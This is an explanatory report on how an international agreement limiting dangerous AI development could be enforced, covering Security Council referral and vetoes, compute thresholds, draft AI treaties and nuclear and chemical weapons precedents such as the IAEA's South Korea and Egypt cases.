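# Enforcing an international AI agreement: responses to non-compliance and referral to the UN Security Council

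## Treaty bodies, the Security Council and the AI agreements that exist

An international agreement to limit dangerous AI development would be a treaty, a set of binding promises between states. If one state breaks its promises, the others may enforce the treaty by asking questions, offering help, withdrawing benefits, imposing sanctions or taking the case to the United Nations Security Council. No such AI treaty exists yet, so the relevant experience comes from treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on the environment.

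States usually set up an organ, called a treaty body, to run a treaty. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, this is a board of governors. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), it is an executive council together with a yearly conference of all the parties, meaning the states that have joined the treaty. Some environmental treaties add a small committee that handles only compliance. A treaty body collects reports and sometimes sends inspectors. If the treaty gives it the power, it can also make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations. Its members are mostly delegates who vote as their governments instruct, so a finding can fail for political reasons even when the technical evidence is good.

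### Why no court or police force stands behind a treaty

By default, international law has no court that can summon any state and no police to carry out a court's orders. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction through a treaty clause, a special agreement or a general declaration. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in place. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can go to the Security Council under Article 94 of the UN Charter, but the loser may hold a veto there. The United States used its veto this way in 1986, after the court ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua.

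The UN also has no troops of its own. Article 43 of the Charter provides for member states to put forces on call for the Council by agreement, but no state has ever signed one.

States comply with most treaties, largely because each wants the others to keep complying. That motive weakens when a state thinks it can cheat in secret and gain a lasting lead, which is the usual fear about advanced AI. Responses to non-compliance therefore matter more in an AI agreement than in, say, a postal convention.

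### The responses, from mildest to most severe

Few treaties provide for every response in the table.

| Response | What happens | Who decides | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The state has to explain a doubtful fact | Treaty body or another party | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX |
| Assistance | Experts or money help the state to comply | Treaty body | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
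| Warning | The treaty body issues a formal caution | Treaty body | Montreal Protocol |
| Loss of benefits | The state loses rights or privileges under the treaty | Treaty body | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII |
| Sanctions | Other states restrict trade, finance or travel | Each state, sometimes on the treaty body's recommendation | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII |
| Referral | The treaty body reports the case to the Security Council | Treaty body; the Council then decides whether to act | IAEA Statute, Article XII |
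| Force | States take military action | Security Council | UN Charter, Article 42 |

A case can skip rows in the table. Referral is also an odd item to rank, because the report to the Council does the accused state little harm by itself. It is near the bottom of the table because of what the Council can do next, including making voluntary sanctions mandatory for every UN member.

Assistance makes sense for a state that wants to comply and lacks the means, but it does nothing about one that is able to comply and has decided to cheat. A treaty body often can't tell at the outset which kind of state it is dealing with.

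### The Security Council

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter, any decision needs nine votes in favour. On everything except procedure, a permanent member can veto a resolution by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. By long practice an abstention doesn't count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can let it pass without endorsing it. Seven members can also block a resolution by abstaining, because that leaves only eight possible votes in favour.

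The effect of a Security Council resolution depends on which chapter of the UN Charter it is adopted under. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council may investigate a dispute and recommend a procedure or terms for settling it, but the states concerned may decline. A Council member that is party to the dispute must abstain from votes under this chapter, although members have often disregarded the rule.

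Chapter VII is the part of the UN Charter with binding force. It begins with Article 39, under which the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and breaking a treaty doesn't automatically amount to one, so the Council is free to do nothing after a referral. The Council settled part of this question for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004, when it affirmed in Resolution 1540 that their proliferation threatens international peace and security. There is no comparable precedent for treating a forbidden AI training run as such a threat.

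Once the Council has made the determination, it can order measures short of force under Article 41. The article's list includes cutting economic relations, communications and diplomatic ties, and in practice the Council has used arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans. A ban on selling advanced chips to the offending state would fit the wording of Article 41. If such measures would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 allows the Council to take action "by air, sea, or land forces". Today the Council does this by authorising willing states to use their own forces.

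Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, whether or not they joined the treaty at issue. This is the main attraction of referral for AI, because a treaty body can direct only the parties to its treaty, whereas a Chapter VII resolution would also bind a country outside it that sells chips or rents out data centres. The drawback is that a permanent member accused of a breach can veto sanctions against itself, since the duty of parties to a dispute to abstain from voting applies to Chapter VI and not to Chapter VII.

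### Chips, training compute and what a violation looks like

Most proposals for limiting AI development regulate chips and training computation ("compute") because inspectors can look for physical hardware and governments can cut off the supply of chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months and draw as much electricity as a large town. Very few companies can make those chips or the machines that print them. A finished model is much harder to control because it is a file that someone can copy quickly and keep on a few disks, and research ideas are even harder to count.

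The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of FLOP that go into training one model. An inspector can estimate that number from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of training

Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity, perform 4 × 10^18 a second in total and pass 10^25 operations (FLOP) after about 29 days. The total can also be estimated from the model, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) processed. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text thus needs about 9 × 10^24. If a company declares the smaller figure while its chip records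 point to a much larger one, the treaty body has a specific discrepancy to raise. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer takes on extra duties but is not banned from training it.

Under a treaty built on these quantities, a violation would be a training run above the limit, an undeclared data centre, or a shipment of chips that never reached its documented destination. Each of these leaves traces, but compute is only a proxy for a model's capability. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable models every year, and a state could comply with the treaty's terms while defeating its purpose.

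The hardware is also very unevenly spread. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, cites figures from a UN scientific panel's first report on AI. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 per cent. The two states best placed to commit a serious violation are therefore both permanent members of the Council.

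### When a company commits the breach

Treaties bind states, but private companies train most of the leading AI models. Under the general law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for its own organs and for companies that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a company trains a forbidden model on its own initiative, that alone does not put its government in breach.

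A treaty can close this gap by requiring each party to outlaw the conduct at home and enforce the law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a duty of this kind. Alternatively, a treaty can make states directly answerable for private activity. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear international responsibility for what their non-governmental entities do in space.

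Suppose a company secretly runs a training job at ten times the permitted compute, and its government discovers the run, stops it and prosecutes the managers. If the treaty requires governments to ban such runs and enforce the ban, this government has complied. If the treaty holds governments responsible for every run on their territory, it is in breach despite having acted well, and it has a reason to hide the next incident. An enforcement duty therefore seems the better design, but it makes a finding of non-compliance harder to reach, because the treaty body would have to judge what a government knew and how hard it tried rather than just count chips and operations.

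It would also have to ask whether the government had any legal power to stop the company. In June 2026 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order that, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, creates a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. If the United States joined a compute treaty, it would probably need new legislation to comply.

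### What exists as of December 2026

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties undertake to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the systems' life. The duty is loose for private companies, because each party must "address risks and impacts" from their activities but declares for itself how it will do so. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry differ. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies, the EU will do so through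 its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

Three exemptions in Article 3 exclude most of what a treaty on dangerous AI would have to cover. Parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests. The Convention does not cover national defence, or research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model of any size, and the Convention would ordinarily not apply while the model stayed in the laboratory.

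The Convention's treaty body is a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but these are "not legally binding in nature", according to the Convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the Conference can help only in a consultative role. The Convention provides for no inspections or sanctions, and no route to the Security Council. The Conference can, however, restrict a party's participation, though not for breaking the AI rules. The party must have lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles or, if it was never a member, the Council of Europe must have cut relations with it on similar grounds. Each party sets up or designates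 domestic bodies for day-to-day supervision, and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

The Convention is not in force either. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and would enter into force at least three months after the fifth. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. Even if enough other signatories had ratified that month, the Convention could not have entered into force before 2027. China has not signed and took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after entry into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

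The UN has two newer institutions, neither of which rests on a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, created both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations with the first report because doing so would politicise the panel's work on evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. The resolution gives neither institution any power to inspect, make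 findings about a state or impose a penalty, and it confines both to non-military AI. The panel could still be useful to a future treaty body, for instance by establishing how much compute a dangerous capability requires.

The Convention and the resolution both leave out military AI, which states have discussed separately for longer, with little to enforce so far. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers the expert group on autonomous weapons that meets under a 1981 weapons convention. After more than ten years of discussion, the group's members agree on core principles, such as that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, but still disagree about whether new rules are necessary. In September 2025, 42 states said they were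 ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying whether it should be legally binding, while others held that existing law was enough.

China is setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Tanner and colleagues count 29 signatory countries, and Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories have endorsed a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

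The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk about AI. They agreed to this during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement contained no limits on what either side may build.

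## What draft AI treaties would do about a violation

Governments have yet to negotiate limits on AI, so the only detailed enforcement clauses are in drafts by researchers and campaigners. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose staff argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It proposes a ban led by the United States and China, and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A second version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by two of the institute's researchers. It has almost the same rules but a much larger governing council. *An international treaty to implement a global compute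 cap* (Miotti, 2023) is far shorter and postpones most of the enforcement.

| Draft | Who finds a violation | Vote | What can follow | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Executive Council, at first only the United States and China | Consensus | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions, a recommendation of protective actions | The commentary allows escalation to the UN; states can also appeal to the Security Council |
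| If Anyone Builds It | Executive Council of 15, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | Majority | The same four measures | The same |
| Miotti | Nobody, until the parties agree on an agency | None set | No penalties; each state enforces the rules at home | Parties must report suspected dangerous AI development to it |

All three texts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Some companies had already passed that limit by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. The enforcement clauses would therefore have to cover AI companies' routine work as well as secret projects.

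### From complaint to penalty

Under Article II of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits and without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to show the excess computation but not the developer's intentions. This makes the accuser's job easier, because a company that wanted a better coding assistant might run much the same training job as one that wanted superintelligence.

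Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about another party, and it also informs the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the treaty's staff of experts, the Coalition Technical Body. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify the facts. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues halved that because digital developments can spread quickly, and they suspect even five days may be too long.

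The deadline for a state to explain itself is too long for a training run just over the 10^24 FLOP limit. A cluster of ten thousand chips that passes 10^25 FLOP in 29 days reaches 10^24 in just under three. A state could acknowledge the complaint and explain itself on time, yet finish the forbidden model before the explanation was due. The deadline is better suited to a run a hundred times larger, which would occupy the same chips for more than nine months.

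The draft relies more on its hardware rules than on its complaints procedure to prevent a sudden violation. Each party must move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To get there in days, a state would have to hide thousands of chips or openly defy the inspectors at a declared site.

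If the accused state's explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council to adjudicate. The Council can supply information that it already holds, ask the Technical Body to compile more, convene closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. Once it determines that a violation took place, Article XI lists four responses:

- require additional monitoring of the state's AI activities, or restrictions on them;
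- require the state to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend "protective actions", the term in Article XII for measures that range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities.

The Council can order the first two measures, but the last two depend on other states choosing to act. The list is open-ended, and Article XI does not require the Council to try mild measures before severe ones.

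Surrender of hardware is the most interesting of the four because a state that hands over its chips loses some of its capacity to repeat the violation. Most treaty penalties discourage cheating but leave the violator's equipment in place. However, Article XI contains no procedure for collecting chips from a government that refuses to surrender them. The Council would then have to fall back on sanctions or protective actions, which depend on other governments' willingness to act.

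The Technical Body can deal with some problems without a formal complaint. It can deny permission for a training run if the developer withholds data, and it can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The Director-General can also change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, although the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. These powers are fast enough to be useful, but they are weak against the two leading states, the United States and China, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Either country could cancel a pause on one of its own runs.

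The UN appears only in the commentary on Article XI, not in its text. There, Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's council can bring serious cases before the General Assembly and the Security Council, and add that their own council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". The commentary doesn't create a power of referral. Negotiators who wanted one would have to write it into the treaty, along with who may refer a case and by what vote.

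A single state can also appeal to the Security Council without the Executive Council's agreement. Article XII lists such an appeal, along with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, among the steps a state should normally take before it resorts to protective actions. A state hardly needs this provision, because Article 35 of the UN Charter already lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Security Council. However, a state acting alone can't bring a formal non-compliance finding.

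### A council of two

The Executive Council's ability to make such a finding against one of its own members depends on Article III. The Council starts with only the United States and China as members, and "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus". The draft does not define "proactive" or include a separate voting rule for violations.

The more natural reading is that a decision to restrict a state's AI work or take its chips is proactive and needs both members. A finding under Article XI could instead be read as a reaction to a complaint, and so not proactive, but that would leave the Council without any rule for making the finding. The distinction makes no practical difference with two members, because a majority of two is two. Neither article bars the accused state from voting on its own case, so the United States can block a finding against itself, and so can China.

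Under Article X, a challenge inspection also requires consensus, so either power can block a case earlier by refusing to let inspectors look for the evidence. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state has no vote.

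Under Article X, once the Council approves an inspection, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties' officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The Council can order up to 20 inspections a year in any one party's territory. The host and the party that requested the inspection must both accept the inspectors, which could cause delay, though the Technical Body is supposed to keep lists of approved people ready. For a country outside the Council, this would be one of the more intrusive regimes in arms control, but the United States and China would each be subject to it only with their own consent.

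The same rule lets each power protect friendly countries. If American intelligence found an undeclared data centre in a country close to China, an inspection would need China's consent. Likewise, inspecting a country close to the United States would need American consent. The remaining parties can file complaints and request inspections, but they cannot vote on either. The Council may invite selected parties into its deliberations. It can also amend the treaty by consensus among its own members, so the other parties cannot change the voting rule.

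Either leading power can thus stop the treaty body from finding it in violation, and can veto sanctions if its accuser goes to the Security Council alone. Blocking the finding also makes the veto less embarrassing, because a government can dismiss a rival's accusation based on secret intelligence as politics more easily than it can dismiss an inspectors' report and a formal finding.

Scher and colleagues chose this structure deliberately. They argue that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. They also expect a small council to respond faster than a large one. Because they doubt that either country would rely on an international body's judgement, Article X has each run its own verification effort and requires the Technical Body to pass them everything it receives, unfiltered.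 If China blocked a finding, the United States could still draw its own conclusion from the inspection results, chip registers and monitoring data.

The Cold War arms treaties between Washington and Moscow worked similarly. Neither side could obtain a formal ruling against the other, and the main sanction for a violation by one was that the other could stop complying too. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. The threat of withdrawal deters cheating when both sides would rather keep the treaty than lose it. But actually withdrawing from an AI treaty would free both countries to resume the race it was meant to stop.

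The draft's withdrawal terms are meant to discourage states from leaving. A state must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must remove or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. After it leaves, the state remains exposed to protective actions. A small country with imported chips might accept those terms under pressure. But if the United States or China had decided to leave, it seems unlikely that either would dismantle its AI industry to comply with the treaty's exit terms.

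### When a veto helps enforcement

Requiring consensus can protect a violator under Article XI, because disagreement blocks the penalty, but under Article IV it restricts training. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, have approved it in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes.

A treaty could get around a divided council by requiring advance permission for as much as possible, so that a deadlock leaves the dangerous activity switched off. Scher and colleagues mention two technical versions in their commentary on withdrawal. Chipmakers could build hardware locks into new AI chips, which would then need regular approval from several parties to keep working. Or the United States and China could agree to install kill switches in their large clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down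 the other's.

Neither device is in the text of the draft, understandably. A kill switch would be the strongest enforcement tool in any of these proposals, because it requires no finding of a violation, no vote and no cooperation from the accused state. But it would also let each government wreck the other's AI industry during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Both sides would have to trust that the switch was secure from theft and misuse, and states with that much trust would have less need for it. Hardware locks that several parties control seem less alarming, since no single rival could shut the chips down permanently, but the chips would still stop working if approval lapsed.

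A more conventional remedy is to take away the accused state's vote. In 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which normally decided by consensus, used a rule of "consensus minus one" to suspend Yugoslavia. The rule let the dozens of other members act without the offender's consent. This remedy only works in a larger council, because in a council of two it would let the accuser convict the accused on its own.

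### Fifteen members and a majority vote

The If Anyone Builds It draft has an Executive Council with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten filled by election for two-year terms. If members can't reach consensus on a matter of substance within 24 hours, they decide by majority vote. The same rule applies to challenge inspections. Appointing or recalling the Director-General requires a two-thirds majority, as does exempting an activity, such as work on medical technology, from the training limits.

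No member of the Executive Council has a veto. If all fifteen members vote, eight votes are enough to send inspectors into the United States or China, or to find either country in violation. The permanent members can't stop the Council from acting by walking out together, because its quorum is ten. Evidence also reaches more parties than in the two-power version. If the agency determines that a declared training run breaks the treaty, it must give every party enough information to judge for itself. A conference of all the parties considers the compliance cases that the Executive Council reports.

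A finding by this council would be useful even if the UN Security Council did not act, because it would give other governments a common set of facts and some political cover for their own sanctions. Sanctions could hurt, because the production of advanced chips depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. But most of those places rely on the United States for their security, so the threat of sanctions would be more credible against China than against the United States.

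Under the draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have no veto in the treaty body, so that body could issue an official finding against a leading power. Referral to the Security Council would add little, because the permanent members could still veto binding sanctions there.

The draft's commentary concedes that the more authority an international agency has, the more the parties have to trust it. Some may think it politically impossible to give up that much control, or may fear that the agency's strongest member will dominate it. The commentary suggests a narrower agreement between the United States and China as an alternative, which is essentially what Scher and colleagues adopted. The two-power agreement looks easier to sign, given how both governments have guarded their vetoes elsewhere, but it could do less about a violation by either of them.

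### Reporting suspicions straight to New York

Miotti's proposed compute-cap treaty would involve the Security Council from the start. Article II would require each party to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats and report to the Council any individual or group it suspects of developing highly dangerous AI. A party could report without waiting for an inspection or a finding.

This gets a case to the Council quickly, and no treaty body can block it. But the Council would receive suspicions from rival governments with no independent experts to pick out the serious ones. The phrase "an individual or group" fits a rogue company or a criminal network, but it fits less clearly in the hardest case, where a government breaks the cap in its own laboratories, and few governments would report themselves.

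The draft treaty provides few responses once a violation has been reported. Each party promises "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and must develop and regularly test emergency plans, for instance to halt a training run as it crosses the limit or to cut off access to a dangerous model. Parties must declare where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips. Two states in dispute must negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice. The draft lists no penalties and sets no voting rule, and a party can leave on six months' notice.

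The gap is partly deliberate, since Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith over an international agency whose main purpose would be to make enforcement effective. Miotti offers the treaty as a template for governments and took some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no penalty clause either. But the nuclear treaty could be brief because the IAEA had existed for more than a decade when states concluded it, with a board that could already report violations to the Security Council. An AI treaty would have no such agency, as the commentary to the If Anyone Builds It draft points out. Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, and its parties might then be bound by its limits for years with nobody to determine whether a state had exceeded them.

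### Conditional pauses and framework conventions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and a co-author, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, states would pause AI when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, determine that its risks have become unacceptable. Loss of control over AI is one risk that could trigger a pause.

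The decision would thus start with people who test models rather than with diplomats, and nobody would have to accuse anyone of anything, which should make the first step easier than a non-compliance finding. Politics could still affect the process because governments fund these institutes and can redirect them, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in 2025 when each dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name. A government could also break the treaty by letting its leading company keep training during a pause. The other parties would then still have to settle who decides that a violation occurred and what they can do about it.

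José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who study AI law and governance, have argued for a framework convention, in which states would first agree on general duties and institutions, then add detailed rules in later protocols. The argument for postponing the hard parts is that more states will join at the start and can adapt the rules as the technology and politics change. States developed the ozone treaties this way, adopting a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Protocol's parties settled the final version of its non-compliance procedure in 1992.

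Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for seven years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10^20, and sixteen H100s could train it in roughly eight hours.

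## How a treaty body establishes that a state has broken the rules

No penalty in the draft AI treaties can apply until someone establishes that a state broke the rules. Under existing treaties, this usually starts with a small discrepancy, such as a declaration that doesn't match a shipping record. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA opened its 2004 inquiry into Egypt after its staff examined documents published by current and former officials of Egypt's atomic energy authority. The documents suggested that Egypt had done nuclear work it never declared.

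The treaty body asks the state for an explanation. If the answer is unconvincing, it can send inspectors, who write a technical report. Finally, member governments vote on whether the facts amount to non-compliance.

### Inspectors' facts and governments' judgment

Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". John Carlson, then head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, interpreted this in *Defining Noncompliance* (2009) as two separate decisions: the inspectors judge whether the facts warrant a finding, and the Board then decides for itself.

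The procedure for chemical weapons has more stages. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one party can first ask another for clarification. If the answer is inadequate, the OPCW's Executive Council can have experts examine the evidence and write a factual report. If doubts remain after 60 days, the complaining party can ask for a special session of all the parties. It can also skip these stages and request a challenge inspection.

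After a challenge inspection, the team reports what it found and how far the state cooperated. The Executive Council then decides whether the state failed to comply. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the Council may make the accuser pay some of the cost.

Inspectors may lack the authority to say who broke the rules. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could establish that someone had used sarin in a town, but it had no mandate to attribute responsibility for chemical attacks (International Peace Institute, 2017). In 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators as well.

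How much proof a finding needs depends partly on how the treaty is written. Carlson argues for the balance of probabilities, because inspectors are unlikely to catch a state in the act. A state facing exposure would rather deny them access and then argue about whether the denial was a violation. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement addresses this by letting the Board act if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, so the Board doesn't have to prove that a weapons programme exists. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, or a government could defeat any case against it by switching off the monitoring equipment.

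### Who votes, and how many votes it takes

| | IAEA | OPCW | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers facts | Permanent inspectors | Permanent inspectors | No standing body |
| Short-notice inspection | The agency requests a special inspection, and the Board can demand access | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it | None |
| Who makes a finding | Board of 35 states | Executive Council of 41 states | Each party for itself |
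| Votes for a finding | Majority of members voting | Two-thirds of all members | No collective vote |

The OPCW's rule on challenge inspections strongly favours the accuser. The Council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. Stopping one takes 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if any eleven members don't vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. Even so, no party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, probably because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of a search that found nothing.

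The IAEA has a lower voting threshold than the OPCW for finding a state in non-compliance, because abstentions don't count at the IAEA. In June 2025, 19 of the IAEA Board's 35 members voted to declare Iran in non-compliance, according to the Saudi Gazette (2025). A 2005 finding passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Both would have failed under the OPCW's rule, which would require 24 votes in favour on a board of 35.

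No state has a veto over findings on the IAEA Board, or on the fifteen-member council in one of the draft AI agreements. But the Board has never made a finding against a permanent member of the Security Council. All five have nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, at facilities they choose to offer.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group of the parties in December 2026 that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not to search a suspected weapons laboratory.

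The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for most of the Biological Weapons Convention's first two decades, and other governments learned its extent mainly from defectors. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories, which both denied. The parties to the convention met in Geneva, heard all three governments and could not agree on a conclusion. They had no inspectors' report, so most governments had to judge the accusation largely by whom they already trusted.

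### South Korea and Egypt

Two IAEA cases from 2004 and 2005 show how much a board's discretion can affect its decision, even when hardly anyone disputes the inspectors' facts.

In November 1997, the IAEA found two particles of uranium with traces of plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. South Korea had declared nothing that could explain them. The sampling method was fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution and did not begin consultations until December 1999. South Korea acknowledged nothing at that time. Further samples confirmed the result in October 2003. The following March, the government said that scientists had carried out a plutonium separation experiment, which it dated to 1982.

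The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the Director General's report to the Board, describes how South Korea refused to let inspectors visit a laser laboratory in Daejeon in December 2002 and again in April 2003. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists there had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made only 200 milligrams, but some of it was enriched to 77 per cent, far above the level that ordinary power reactors use. Inspectors also learned of about 154 kilograms of uranium metal that South Korea had produced in the 1980s without reporting it.

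The Board discussed the case on 26 November 2004 and agreed on a statement by its chair instead of adopting a resolution (IAEA, 2004). The chair called the failure to report "of serious concern" but said that the quantities were not significant, the experiments had apparently stopped and South Korea was cooperating. He did not use the term "non-compliance". Song Young-wan, a South Korean foreign ministry official, had already noted with approval that the inspectors' report used the phrase "failure to report" instead, according to Business Recorder.

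Egypt's case reached the Board three months later. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, some enriched fuel rods and a series of experiments, the latest in 2003. Its government cited "differing interpretations" of its obligations. The Board again settled for a chair's statement and, unlike in South Korea's case, did not ask for the inspectors' report to be published.

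Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, thinks the Board got both cases wrong. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he argues that years of undeclared work are non-compliance whatever the amounts involved, and that the Board was bound to report both cases to the Security Council. He suspects the Board had political reasons for not doing so, because South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and the Board had not yet found Iran, whose violations were much worse, in non-compliance. Iran later used the inconsistency to defend itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009) records a similar complaint from the analyst James Acton, who noted that the United States had raised few public concerns about violations by South Korea, its ally.

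Carlson defends the Board's discretion. If every breach counted as non-compliance, he argues, the Security Council's agenda would fill with cases that had no bearing on international peace. He would consider whether a breach could matter for nuclear weapons: whether material was diverted, whether the state meant to scale up production and whether it obstructed inspectors. He answers no to all three for South Korea and Egypt. The quantities involved support his view, since the fuel in the Seoul experiment contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

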